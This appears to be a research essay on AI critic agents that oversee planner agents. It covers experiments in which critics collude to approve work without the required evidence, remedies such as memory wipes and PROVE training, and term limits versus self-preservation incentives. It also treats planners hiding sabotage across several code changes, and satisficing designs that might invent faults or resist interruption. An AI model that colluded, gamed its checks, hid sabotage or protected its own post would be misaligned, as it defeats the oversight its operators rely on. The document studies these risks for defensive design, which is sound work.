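How fast agents return to colluding after a memory wipe varies greatly between models. When Cahyono wiped both memories and left the reward on, both agents had again accepted in two episodes within five episodes in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, 4 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. Leaving one colluder in place raised the figures to 15 of 30 for GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 for Gemini, while DeepSeek's was already at its maximum. If the experienced agent has learned to approve work without proper scrutiny, it would be better to end both terms at once than to stagger them, as companies often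 do so that an experienced colleague can help a newcomer settle in.

A newcomer from another developer helped only somewhat. Across the six combinations of different models, collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. It was slowest to return between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, where it did so within five episodes in 13 of 30 runs, compared with only 3 of 30 when both agents were fresh. The speed depended largely on the newcomer's own model, so a company should choose a replacement that is slow to relax the rule when it starts from scratch, not just one that differs from the incumbent.

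Outsiders have been more disruptive in price-setting. Cahyono notes that collusion among Q-learning sellers is fragile when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the rival it trained with. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that adding a seller that set its prices at random lowered prices more than a warning in the prompt or a simulated fine for damages did. Unlike Cahyono's newcomers, which received the same lessons as everyone else, a random seller doesn't learn to collude. This suggests that an outside critic helps most when it doesn't receive the feedback that misled the others.

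### Wiping part of the memory

A full wipe erases useful project knowledge along with the habit, so the company would prefer to delete only what carries the habit. Cahyono tried this by stopping the reward without notice and removing one part of both agents' memories.

| Part removed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Messages between the agents | 0 | 100 | 45 |
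| Private reflections | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26 | 99 | 100 |

Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases. Deleting the reflections had little effect, although many agents first justify relaxing the rule there. By the time collusion has formed, the messages and the reasons for earlier verdicts contain the same lesson. A company couldn't tell in advance which part to delete, and deleting any single part wasn't enough to stop collusion with DeepSeek.

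Cutting memories by age worked better in a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories. After the reward stopped, agents that remembered only their last two episodes never colluded in 25 episodes. Agents that remembered the last five colluded in 6 of the first 25 episodes and none of the next 25, while those with full memory colluded in 18 of 25 in both periods. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. The pilot doesn't show what a rolling memory would do while the misleading feedback continues, because each new episode would then add the same lesson to memory again.

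### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues leave the memory and the feedback alone and train the agents to resist them. The most obvious change would be a larger penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with a further penalty of λ for accepting work that turns out to be faulty. Without the log, accepting earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average and rejecting earns 1 − 2p. Rejecting is the better choice only if

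λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 points at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99. The catch reward in the solver-auditor game had to grow in the same way.

Their method, PROVE, makes the reward depend on whether the evidence arrived. A program compares the messages with the peer's actual log and scores the verdict as follows.

| What the critic received | Accept | Reject |
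|---|---:|---:|
| Complete log, and the work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, and the work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, accepting scores 1 point less than rejecting, whatever p is. The correct verdict scores best when the log is available, so a critic that might receive logs can't maximize its reward by rejecting everything.

PROVE then credits each action with the result it affects. A message gets the average score of the two verdicts it could influence, and the agent's work on its own task gets credit for a correct answer. Leaving out this last part lowered the share of tasks solved after four rounds of training from 86.7% to 80.8% and raised collusion from 8.3% to 25.0%. The planner and critic share the same weights, so training only the critic's verdicts had reduced the planner's skill.

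PROVE gives each reflection the score that the agent's verdict earns in the *next* episode, so credit crosses the boundary between reviews, which strict episodic training rules out. This looks fairly safe, because the credit reaches only one episode ahead. The next verdict's score also depends on the log and the quality of the work, so a note praising the critic's own record wouldn't raise it. The method also shows how to train a critic to keep useful notes without rewarding it for staying in the role longer.

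Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, with full memory and the usual misleading feedback. Both agents accepted without the log in 1% of episodes, down from 65% before training. The share of single verdicts that accepted without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. The share of tasks solved across all the tests hardly changed, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%.

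The trained agents rejected more often, so they were told 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. After such feedback, the trained agents wrote a reflection relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. When they wrote one, they acted on it in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the untrained agents.

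This training works even when the critic's partner is untrained. When paired with an untrained agent, the trained critic accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained agent did so in 69%. The training also worked when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. But all these tests used the same game and much the same requirement, so a critic trained to wait for a log might still learn to skip some other check.

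### How short a term would have to be

Results for the untrained Qwen model give a rough idea of what short terms could achieve. None of the ten pairs colluded in the first episode, but all of them did in the sixth. If a pair whose memories are wiped behaves like a new pair, the share of episodes with collusion would depend on the length of the term.

| Episodes before both memories are wiped | Episodes in which both agents accept |
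|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 22.5% |
| 6 | 43% |
| 10 | 65% |

These figures come from only ten runs, but they suggest that a term would have to be limited to a single episode to do as well as PROVE, which would leave the critic with no memory of earlier reviews. Other models would need different limits. In the histories Cahyono saved, collusion took about three episodes to form for DeepSeek, six for GPT-6-Luna and nearly seven for Gemini. A company would have to measure this for its own critic, and again whenever it changed the model or the kind of work.

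Short terms still have one advantage over PROVE. A full wipe erases everything in the critic's memory, including habits nobody has noticed, while PROVE trains the critic not to break a rule that developers have already written down. PROVE also needs a program that can tell whether the evidence required by the rule has arrived. Luo and colleagues suggest that a rule of approving code only after the tests pass would qualify, but they accept that the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. A critic that has to decide whether a design is secure can't be trained this way.

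The company can also combine the two remedies. Training would allow longer terms, so the critic could keep its knowledge of the project, and an occasional wipe would remove habits that the training missed. The tests stopped at ten episodes, so it is unknown how long those terms could be.

### Obeying the rule and finding faults

The fall from 65% to 1% measures obedience to a rule that the agents couldn't satisfy, and is weak evidence about their checking power. When the logs didn't fit, neither the trained nor the untrained agents had what they needed to tell faulty work from correct work. Luo and colleagues' published rates imply that the trained agents then rejected 25 of 26 faulty pieces of work and 164 of 174 correct ones, a checking power of 96% at a false-alarm rate of 94%. The untrained agents rejected 5 of the 26 and 50 of the 174, so they were slightly more likely to reject correct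 work than faulty work.

The trained agents' record is more informative where the logs could be sent. Their checking power rose from 31% before training (8 of 26 faulty pieces of work rejected) to 46% after it (13 of 28). But their false-alarm rate also rose, from about 3% to 8%, so some of the extra catches may reflect a greater readiness to reject. The samples are also small.

Cahyono's last main test suggests that colluders could still check work. He told the agents that complete logs could now get through, and made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Alice accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, compared with none of 135 when both agents' memories had been wiped. The planted faults may have been easier to spot than the agents' own mistakes in Luo and colleagues' runs, where only about half of the logs arrived in full. Still, agents that had been accepting work without checking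 it began to check as soon as they could, without a penalty or a wipe.

The colluders' misconduct was also narrow. In a further pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". The colluders did not lie in any of their 60 answers. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, the colluders accepted faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases.

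A company that finds its critic approving work without the required check should therefore first ask whether the critic can do that check. Suppose the critic is required to run the full test suite, which takes an hour, but its machine stops every run after ten minutes. Engineers complain whenever the critic blocks a good change because the run didn't finish, so it learns to approve changes on partial results. A new critic would learn the same thing within a few reviews. A longer time limit would solve the problem and let the critic keep its memory.

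These experiments also don't show that the agents valued their posts. Nothing they did in the game affected whether they took part in the next episode, so d was zero in the earlier condition g > d × V, and continuation value couldn't influence the verdict however large it was. The wipes worked because they deleted a lesson the agents had learned from feedback, so they would have worked equally well on agents with no interest in staying.

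To test whether a fixed term weakens a critic's stake in its post, the company would need a critic that can influence its own renewal. It could tell some copies that their term ends after 20 reviews whatever happens, and tell others that engineers will read their notes and decide whether to renew them. If only the second group praised its own record, the fixed term would be working. The earlier role-reversal test, in which a model judges its own replacement, would be a second measure. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias towards keeping one's own place was strongest when the candidate was less than 2% better, so the company should run this test with two critics of nearly equal skill.

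## What a checker loses when it has no future in the post

Removing a critic's stake in its post could weaken its checking in two ways. A critic that gains nothing from a good record may put less effort into each review, and a critic that sees only one review may miss a fault that the planner has spread over several. The company can supply the missing information without giving the critic a future in the post. The loss of effort is harder to judge because it depends on whether the critic has any reason to avoid effort.

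### The case for a future

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, makes the formal case for giving an AI agent a future. Su proposes managing long-lived agents rather like employees, with budgets, permissions and bonuses that depend on verified results. In the underlying model, an agent does one job after another and chooses between high and low effort each time. High effort succeeds with probability p_H and costs c_H, while low effort succeeds with probability p_L and costs c_L. Someone checks a share s of the results and pays a bonus w for each success they confirm. On average, one job is worth

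u_H = w × s × p_H − c_H with high effort, and

u_L = w × s × p_L − c_L with low effort.

If a check reveals a failure, the bonuses stop for good and the agent earns nothing more. The discount factor δ measures how much the agent values the next job compared with the present one, so an agent with no future has a δ of zero. According to Su's persistence theorem, when u_L is larger than u_H the agent keeps up high effort exactly when

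δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / u_L.

Suppose engineers check half of the critic's verdicts, and the company pays it a bonus of 1 for each verdict they find right. The critic is right 50% of the time if it skims a change, which takes no effort, and 90% of the time if it reads carefully, which takes effort equivalent to 0.25. A careful review is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.20 and a skimmed one 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so skimming is better in any single review. By Su's formula, the critic will still read carefully if its discount factor is at least 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

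The threshold falls when checks become more frequent, so Su treats a long relationship as a substitute for monitoring and recommends rewarding agents for staying, for example by holding back part of an agent's budget until it has stayed for a set number of performance reviews. Su also warns that an agent that values continued operation has something to lose from termination, and that a capable enough agent can learn to protect its future. His safeguards are limited permissions for new agents, several independent checks, and resets that don't need the agent's agreement. He also wants corrigibility as a separate requirement. These measures make it harder for the agent to resist replacement but don't remove its reason to resist.

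### Bad luck and lucky escapes

Su's proof doesn't quite match the contract it describes. It compares an agent that works hard and earns u_H forever with one that slacks once, earns u_L and then gets nothing. Under the contract, the bonuses end only when a check reveals a failure, so slacking doesn't always end them and hard work sometimes does. The careful critic is wrong 10% of the time and engineers check half of its verdicts, so it loses its bonuses through bad luck in 5% of reviews. Engineers catch the skimming critic in 25% of reviews.

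With f_H and f_L for these chances of 5% and 25%, the critic reads carefully when

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / [(1 − f_H) × u_L − (1 − f_L) × u_H].

In the example, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 0.0875, or about 0.57. Setting f_H to 0 and f_L to 1 reduces the formula to Su's. If δ is just the chance that another review follows, a critic at Su's threshold does 1.25 reviews in total on average, and a critic at the corrected threshold does 2.3.

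The condition is simpler in terms of continuation value, V. A confirmed success earns it w and a revealed failure costs it V, so careful reading pays when

w + V ≥ (c_H − c_L) / [s × (p_H − p_L)].

The right-hand side is 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25, so with a bonus of 1, the future must be worth at least 0.25. But the company can get the same effort from a critic with no future by raising the bonus to 1.25, deducting 0.25 for each failure that a check reveals, or checking 62.5% of verdicts instead of half.

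The example shows that Su goes too far in writing that, when verification is imperfect or effort is costly, an agent without a future can't sustain high effort "no matter how large the bonus". Another theorem in the same paper gives the bonus that would be enough, the right-hand side of the condition above. Su's claim holds only if nobody checks the work, effort doesn't improve it, or something caps the bonus. Employers have such a cap because they won't pay more for a job than it is worth. A training reward is just a number, so that cap doesn't apply, but large rewards can cause other problems, as when Bottman and Oblomkov's models began objecting to correct programs.

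A future does let the company check less often, within limits.

| Share of verdicts checked | Discount factor needed, Su's formula | Discount factor needed, corrected | Bonus needed with no future |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 31.25% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both discount factors assume a bonus of 1. If engineers check fewer than 31.25% of verdicts, that bonus isn't enough even for a critic that values every future review as much as the present one. In this example, an endless future can cut the checks the company needs by at most half.

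A fixed term preserves nearly all of the critic's effort. Suppose the term is 20 reviews and the critic values them equally. It skims the 20th because nothing follows. In the 19th, the one remaining review is worth 0.25 to the critic, just enough for careful reading to break even. In every earlier review the future is worth more, so the critic reads carefully. A known end date undoes deals with the planner all the way back to the start. It doesn't undo effort that way, because the last bonus is worth having even with nothing after it.

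A critic that makes this effort also has a stake in keeping its post. In this example, the critic's continuation value after its first review is about 2.5. If a note praising its own record raised its chance of staying by ten percentage points, the note would be worth 0.25 to the critic, more than the 0.20 it earns from a careful review.

### Whether effort costs a trained critic anything

The whole calculation depends on an effort cost of 0.25. Such a cost is plausible for people, who get tired and have other things to do, but Su acknowledges that he offers little evidence that AI agents have one. The weights that govern effort in his simulation are modelling choices, not measurements of a real agent. Removing tenure from his full scheme changed its return, the value of the completed work divided by its cost, by only 0.1%.

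Su explains that the bonuses and checks in the simulation already made effort worthwhile, so a future in the post wasn't needed to motivate it. In another comparison, tenure raised effort by 2.2% when checks were weak and by 4.8% when they were stronger, although the theorem suggests that tenure should matter more when checks are weak. In both cases, the bonus was still large enough to make effort worthwhile. Su never simulated weak checks together with a small bonus, where the theorem would apply, and calls doing so the most important follow-up.

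He also gave real models 60 office tasks, such as finding a free 90-minute slot in a set of calendars. Some prompts told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With these prompts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate went from 90% to 86.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.62), and it used about 7% more tokens. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, with a longer thinking budget and a second attempt after a failure, raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the overall cost.

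The model may not have believed the promise, and three of the four task types were too easy to show any benefit from trying harder. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that a model with a fixed budget has little spare effort to hold back.

A trained critic avoids effort mainly when its training taught it to. Developers may deduct points for long answers or long running times, as the solver-auditor game did for each audit. A critic can also learn to stop early without any deduction, if a quick approval earns as much as a careful one. Developers control the rewards and deductions in both cases. In the example, if the company lowers the deduction for a careful review from 0.25 to below 0.20, a bonus of 1 and checks on half of the verdicts are enough to make the critic read carefully, even with no future in the post.

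Laziness may also have a source other than the reward. Models learn from human writing, in which people often coast through their last weeks in a job, and a critic might imitate them. The company could test this by telling some copies of the critic that this review is their last and others that many more will follow. It could then compare how many tests each group runs and how many planted faults each group finds.

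### Governors, judges and auditors

There is much more evidence about people. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument against barring presidents from serving again in *The Federalist 72* (1788, reprinted in *The Founders' Constitution* under *Article 2, Section 1, Clause 1*). He thought the rule would reduce their "inducements to good behaviour", tempt a greedy president to take what he could while he had the chance, and waste presidents' experience as soon as they had acquired it.

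Term limits for US state governors allow a test of this. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared governors who could run again with those who couldn't, using data from 1950 to 1986. They treated a term limit as a change in the governor's discount rate, much as Su does for agents. Taxes and spending responded to a limit when the governor was a Democrat, and they concluded that limits lowered state income while in force. But when they extended the data to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded.

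Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, explain why by separating motive from competence. Between 1950 and 2000, 14 states that had limited governors to one term began to allow two. First-term governors before and after the change had equal time in office, but only those after it could seek another term. Governors in their only term and governors in their second could not stay on, but the second-term governors had more experience and had already won reelection. The table compares governors limited to a single term with first-term governors who could run again and with second-term governors, after adjusting for differences between states and years.

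| Outcome | First term, could run again | Second term, couldn't run again |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spending per person | about 4.8% lower | about 4.1% lower |
| Taxes per person | about 3.9% lower | about 3.0% lower |
| State borrowing cost | 0.058 points lower | 0.068 points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The chance of re-election and a record of having won it mattered about equally to how governors performed. As more states allowed second terms, more of the governors facing a term limit had already been re-elected. Their competence offset their loss of motive, so the loss didn't show up in Besley and Case's later data.

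These effects are modest, and lower spending counts as better performance only if voters want it. Governors also make policy rather than check it. Members of Congress do work closer to a critic's, because they judge other people's proposals. In the research that Alt and colleagues review, members about to retire vote less often. Some studies find no significant change in how they vote when they do turn up, while others find that they vote more sincerely. A critic with no future might similarly do less work but report more honestly.

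In *The Federalist 78* (1788), Hamilton defended a different arrangement for judges, who would keep their posts for as long as they behaved well. He argued that periodic reappointment would destroy their independence because they would try to please whoever reappointed them. In the earlier condition for reporting a fault, g > d × V, tenure leaves V high but makes d zero, because judges value the post but can't lose it over an unwelcome verdict.

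Alt and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and Huber that supports Hamilton's concern. Gordon and Huber found that judges who face competitive partisan elections hand down harsher sentences than judges who face a simple vote on whether to keep them. They attribute this mostly to the judges' incentives, and less to differences in who becomes a judge. A critic's work resembles a judge's more than a governor's. If a critic works harder because it hopes for renewal, its verdicts may also drift toward whatever the engineers who renew it like to read. The company can't adopt Hamilton's solution of permanent tenure, since it has to be able to remove the critic at any time. But it can fix the length of the critic's term in advance, so that ordinary verdicts don't affect the critic's future.

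Company auditors have the job most like a critic's, because they look for faults in other people's accounts. Since 2002, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the partner who leads an audit to hand over after five years, but it doesn't require companies to change audit firms. In a US General Accounting Office survey described in TXCPA's *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024), 79% of the larger audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies that responded thought that changing firms would raise the risk of a failed audit in the new firm's early years. The respondents had their own reasons to dislike rotation, so this is weak evidence by itself.

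Studies disagree on whether a new audit partner improves audit quality. A US study reported in CPA Practice Advisor (2020) found no improvement in the first year or two after a new partner took over, and some sign of a decline. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Audit* examined a system that rotates both partners and firms. Judging by companies' reported earnings and how investors responded to them, quality appeared to improve after a change of partner, but changing the firm brought no measurable further improvement.

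*Mandatory Audit Rotation*, an international study, found that audit quality improved on average after countries introduced rotation rules, but was lower in the year before and the year after an auditor changed. The study links both declines to a lack of knowledge about the client, which makes sense for a new auditor. But an outgoing auditor should know the client well, so the decline before the change looks more like a loss of effort.

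These findings carry over to AI critics only in part. Human term limits affect who applies for a job, but models don't apply for jobs. A new auditor also needs months to learn what the old one knew, whereas a new copy of a critic starts with the same general skill and can read a complete file in minutes. Most importantly, letting governors run again both allows voters to keep the good ones and makes governors work harder in the hope of staying. A company can keep a good critic without using the prospect of staying to motivate it. It can use the same weights for years because they do well on planted faults in archived changes, while rewarding each review separately.

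*Mandatory Audit Rotation* suggests that outgoing auditors leave detailed handover files. For an AI critic, such files could replace most of what a long-serving reviewer would remember, including faults that show up only across several reviews.

### A fault spread over eight changes

Suppose a planner sabotages the refund program by splitting the damage into eight changes. The first moves the check for duplicate refunds into a shared function. The next lets other parts of the program switch that function off, supposedly to speed up testing. Another shortens how long the program keeps records of past requests, and the last alters a default setting. Each change has a plausible purpose and passes its tests, but together they let duplicate refunds through.

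Before reading anything, the critic puts the odds of sabotage at 1 to 1,000. Each of the eight changes is twice as likely to appear in a sabotaged project as in an honest one, so each doubles the odds. After k changes the odds are

2^k to 1,000.

| Changes the critic has seen | Estimated chance of sabotage |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 6.0% |
| 8 | 20.4% |

A critic that sees only one change is right not to raise an alarm, because about 998 out of 1,000 such alarms would be false. If eight critics each review a different change, each lets its change through for the same reason. More effort wouldn't help, because most of the evidence is in the seven changes that each critic doesn't see.

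Whether a critic with the full record raises an alarm depends on its rewards. With the catch reward of 11.5 from the solver-auditor game, the critic objects once the chance of a fault exceeds 5%, so it would stop the sixth change. With the original catch reward of 1, the threshold is 40% and it would accept all eight. A more practical response to a 20% chance is to ask an engineer to look at the changes together, which is much less disruptive than blocking the work.

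The 20% figure also assumes that the eight clues are independent, which they often won't be. If 5% of honest projects are undergoing a planned rewrite that makes all eight changes as likely as sabotage would, the chance of sabotage falls from 20% to about 1.8%. A critic that has worked on the project for months might know about such a rewrite, but one that receives only the eight changes would not, so its file should include the project's plans as well as the code.

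### Giving the critic a record without giving it a future

Episodic rewards don't limit what the critic may read before it acts. A new critic that receives all eight changes at the start of its review can reach the same 20% estimate as one that reviewed each change as it arrived, and its continuation value is still zero. The company's version-control system already holds most of the necessary record, because it keeps every past change with its date and author. The critic doesn't have to write or maintain that record.

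A critic that rereads the previous seven changes whenever a new one arrives reads eight times as much code as one that reads only the new change. If the company instead adds one broader review after every eight changes, the reading only doubles, but a fault may already be in service by then. The company could have the critic reread the history for every change to payments and use periodic reviews for less sensitive code.

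A periodic review can be a single episode with its own reward, which is also much better for training than reviewing changes one at a time. Suppose the company asks the critic for the probability of sabotage and rewards it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. In a review of one change, correctly saying 0.2% instead of 0.1% raises the expected reward by about 0.0004. In a review of all eight, correctly saying 20% instead of 0.1% raises it by about 0.9, more than 2,000 times as much. A critic trained only on single changes therefore has almost no incentive to pay attention to weak clues. To train it on whole histories, the company can split planted faults across archived changes.

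The code's history leaves out some useful information. A critic may find a change slightly odd but not worth reporting, and a long-serving critic with a memory could recall this later. The company can ask for such observations in a separate part of each report and, as with other notes, reward them within the same review.

Records can also bring back some of the problems that a fresh start was meant to remove. Notes can carry habits from one critic to the next, as the earlier memory experiments showed. Old verdicts can also mislead. In the example, seven approvals in a row look reassuring even though each came from a critic that had seen only a fraction of the evidence. The new critic should therefore study the changes and test results and record its own verdict before it sees the earlier ones.

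The planner also writes part of the record, including code comments and the description of each change. It could use these to explain away the pattern in advance, for example by mentioning a rewrite that nobody has planned. Each entry should show who wrote it, and the project's plans should come from the engineers.

The record could also restore a critic's stake in keeping its post if it lists which critic found which bugs and engineers use it to decide which critic to keep. The company needs this information to measure checking power, but it can store it separately, where critics can't read or change it.

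To test whether the file is good enough, the company could plant faults that each span several changes and give them to two critics. One would remember doing all the earlier reviews, and the other would have only the file. If both find the same share of the faults at the same false-alarm rate, the first critic's experience adds nothing beyond the file. If the critic with only the file finds fewer, the engineers can look at what the experienced critic relied on and add it to the file.

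## Satisficing: a critic that stops at good enough

A critic with a good file and no prospect of staying in its post can still push too hard within one review. If every extra point counts, it has a reason to add another pedantic objection, keep the test machine a little longer or delay stopping when ordered to. Satisficing limits this by setting a target and giving no value to anything beyond it.

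### Simon's rule

The idea of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists usually assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone can do this in a complicated situation. He proposed that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examine their options in turn, and take the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers more. When Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, the number of lines of play to examine fell from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.

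Simon mainly valued the savings in computation, and he still did in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). In AI safety, the hope is that satisficing will also restrain a system. Let a policy π be a complete way of behaving, and let V(π) be the total reward it earns on average. The rule is then to accept any policy for which

V(π) ≥ T,

where T is the target. Suppose the target is 5 and an ordinary review earns 6. A critic that first obtained more computing power might earn 60, but by this rule 60 is no better than 6. A longer term is no better either, so a critic that expects to meet its target has nothing to gain from praising its own record.

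### Drastic ways to meet a modest target

The rule ranks the policy that earns 60 no lower than the ordinary review, so the critic may choose either. Simon's procedure would take whichever satisfactory option comes up first, but he had no theory of the order in which people examine their options. For a trained critic, an ordinary review would probably come up first because its training included many of them, but that protection comes from the training, not the target.

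In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer will do at least as well on average, because it always takes the action with the highest expected value and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach its target.

A commenter on the essay gives the example of Sally, who wants at least 9 paperclips on average. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she is offered 9 but can refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect 9. To meet her target, Sally would have to become a maximizer or commit before the toss to refusing the 9, in which case she would behave like a maximizer anyway.

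Armstrong's argument is strongest when the target is hard to reach. A critic that can reach its target by reading the code doesn't need to become a maximizer, although the satisficing rule gives it no reason to avoid becoming one. A software critic usually can't rewrite itself, but it may be able to start a helper agent and tell it to find as many faults as possible. Another commenter warns that such a helper may keep working after the satisficer has reached its target. The company can prevent this by shutting down all helpers when the review ends.

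### Gambles and endless precaution

A target for the average score also lets a critic gamble. Suppose a report of a fatal fault earns 10 points if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A guess with a 50% chance of being right is worth 5 points on average, so a critic with a target of 5 could file that one guess and stop. The company can prevent this by capping the points at 5 before taking the average. The guess is then worth only 2.5 points, less than five solid reports of minor faults.

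However, a critic that maximizes a capped score is still a maximizer. Armstrong observes that such an agent might repeatedly count the paperclips it already has, because counting makes it slightly more certain that it has enough. The same problem arises if the critic maximizes its chance of reaching the target. Suppose it needs five valid reports and each is 99% likely to be valid.

| Reports filed | Chance that at least five are valid |
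|---:|---:|
| 5 | 95.1% |
| 6 | 99.85% |
| 7 | 99.997% |

The chance never reaches 100%, so the critic can always gain a little by raising it. Some of this extra caution would help the company, because a critic that looks for more faults than it needs may find a serious one. But the critic could also raise its chances by pressing the engineers to accept its reports, or by making sure nobody interrupts it.

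Requiring the critic to stay above its target creates the opposite problem. Armstrong points out in the comments that an agent with this requirement could blind itself or switch itself off once its expected score reached the target, since new evidence could then no longer lower that score. A code critic might refuse to recheck its own reports for the same reason.

### Designs that aim for a range

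Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project based at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that designs agents to meet goals without maximizing anything. He is one of the four authors of *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which gives an algorithm for this. The developers specify an *aspiration*, a range in which the agent's average total should fall. It can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, and it can cover several scores at once. With a single score, the algorithm works as follows:

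1. It calculates the lowest and highest average totals the agent could reach from each situation and after each action.
2. At each step it picks an action freely, either at random or by some safety criterion.
3. If that action can't lead to a total in the range, it shifts the range until the action can reach it, shrinking it if necessary. It then adds a second action that errs in the other direction, and draws lots between them so that the average stays in the original range.
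4. It carries out the action drawn, takes that action's range into the next situation, and repeats the process.

Suppose the aspiration is 4 to 6 points. A quick read of the code can earn 0 to 4, so its range becomes 2 to 4. Running the payment tests can earn 6 to 12, so their range becomes 6 to 8. Choosing between the two by coin toss gives an average of 4 to 6.

Dima and colleagues prove that the average total will fall in the range if it was reachable at the start. This rules out a policy that earns 60 points every time. But a critic that earned 60 points one time in twelve and otherwise did nothing would average 5, which is in the range. They therefore suggest using the freedom in the second step to favor actions that keep the total from varying much, stay close to how people behave, or avoid situations where a malfunction could cause great disorder. They also recommend keeping the choice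 partly random, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

The design also lets developers limit endless precaution by setting the required chance of success below 100%. If the critic in the table needs only a 95% chance of having five valid reports, it can stop after filing five.

The evidence so far mostly concerns whether the method is practical. In simulations with randomly generated decision trees, the algorithm's setup work grew roughly in proportion to the number of scores. Preliminary experiments also suggested that an agent with one score could learn its policy by reinforcement learning. Neither result shows how such an agent would behave if it had a chance to gain resources or resist shutdown.

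### Five minor faults and one fatal fault

Suppose a change to the refund program contains five minor faults worth 1 point each and one fatal fault, worth 10, that would make the company pay duplicate refunds. A maximizing critic that can find all six faults reports them all and scores 15 points. A critic with a target of 5 points can stop after reporting the five minor faults, leaving the fatal one unreported.

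How often this happens depends on the order in which the critic finds the faults. If the order is random, a critic with a target of 5 misses the fatal fault one time in six, when that fault would have come last. But minor faults are often easier to spot, and if the critic always finds them first, it misses the fatal fault every time.

| Target | Finds the fatal fault, random order | Finds it, minor faults first | Can honestly reach the target if only the minor faults exist |
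|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0% | Yes |
| 5 | 83% | 0% | Yes |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | No |

These figures assume that the critic would find every fault if it kept reading. If it would find only 75% of fatal faults, as in the first example, a target of 5 lowers its checking power to 62.5% in the random case.

To reach a target of 6, the critic must find the fatal fault, because the minor ones add up to only 5. But most changes have no fatal fault. If a change contains only the five minor ones, an honest critic falls a point short however carefully it reads. A critic can still reach the target by inventing a fault or reporting one fault as two. If 960 of 1,000 changes are like this, the target rewards dishonest reports in 96% of reviews.

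The planner can also exploit the target. It could leave five obvious minor faults in its work so that a critic with a target of 5 stops before reaching the part that matters. A maximizing critic would report those faults and keep reading.

### Learning with a target that is too low or too high

A satisficing critic can also stop too early while learning to review. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a learning rule that makes an agent stop exploring once it finds an action that exceeds its target. If a critic learned that checking the code's style usually earned enough points, it would settle on style checks and might never learn to test for duplicate refunds.

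Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied what happens when the target is too high. Their agent gives each action the value

share of past trials × (average reward − target),

and takes the action with the highest value. If an action beats the target, the agent tends to stay with it. If every action falls short, the values are all negative, and the actions it has tried least look best because their shortfall is multiplied by a small share. The agent then keeps switching between actions. For a critic that can't reach its target honestly, inventing a fault could be one of the actions it has rarely tried.

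In the simulations, an agent chose repeatedly among eight actions that each paid 1 or 0 with a fixed probability. When the target was 1, which no action could reliably reach, the agent never settled on one action, and the reward it lost by not always choosing the best one grew steadily. Lowering the target in response to the results reduced the loss. The agent did well with a fixed target halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions. But setting that target requires knowing both averages, and since only the best action meets it, satisficing then amounts to maximizing.

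Simon also expected people to lower their targets when satisfactory options are hard to find and raise them when such options are easy to find. This is risky for a critic, because faults are hard to find both when the work is good and when the planner has hidden them well. A planner that hid its faults for long enough could lead the critic to lower its target.

### What the target would have to know in advance

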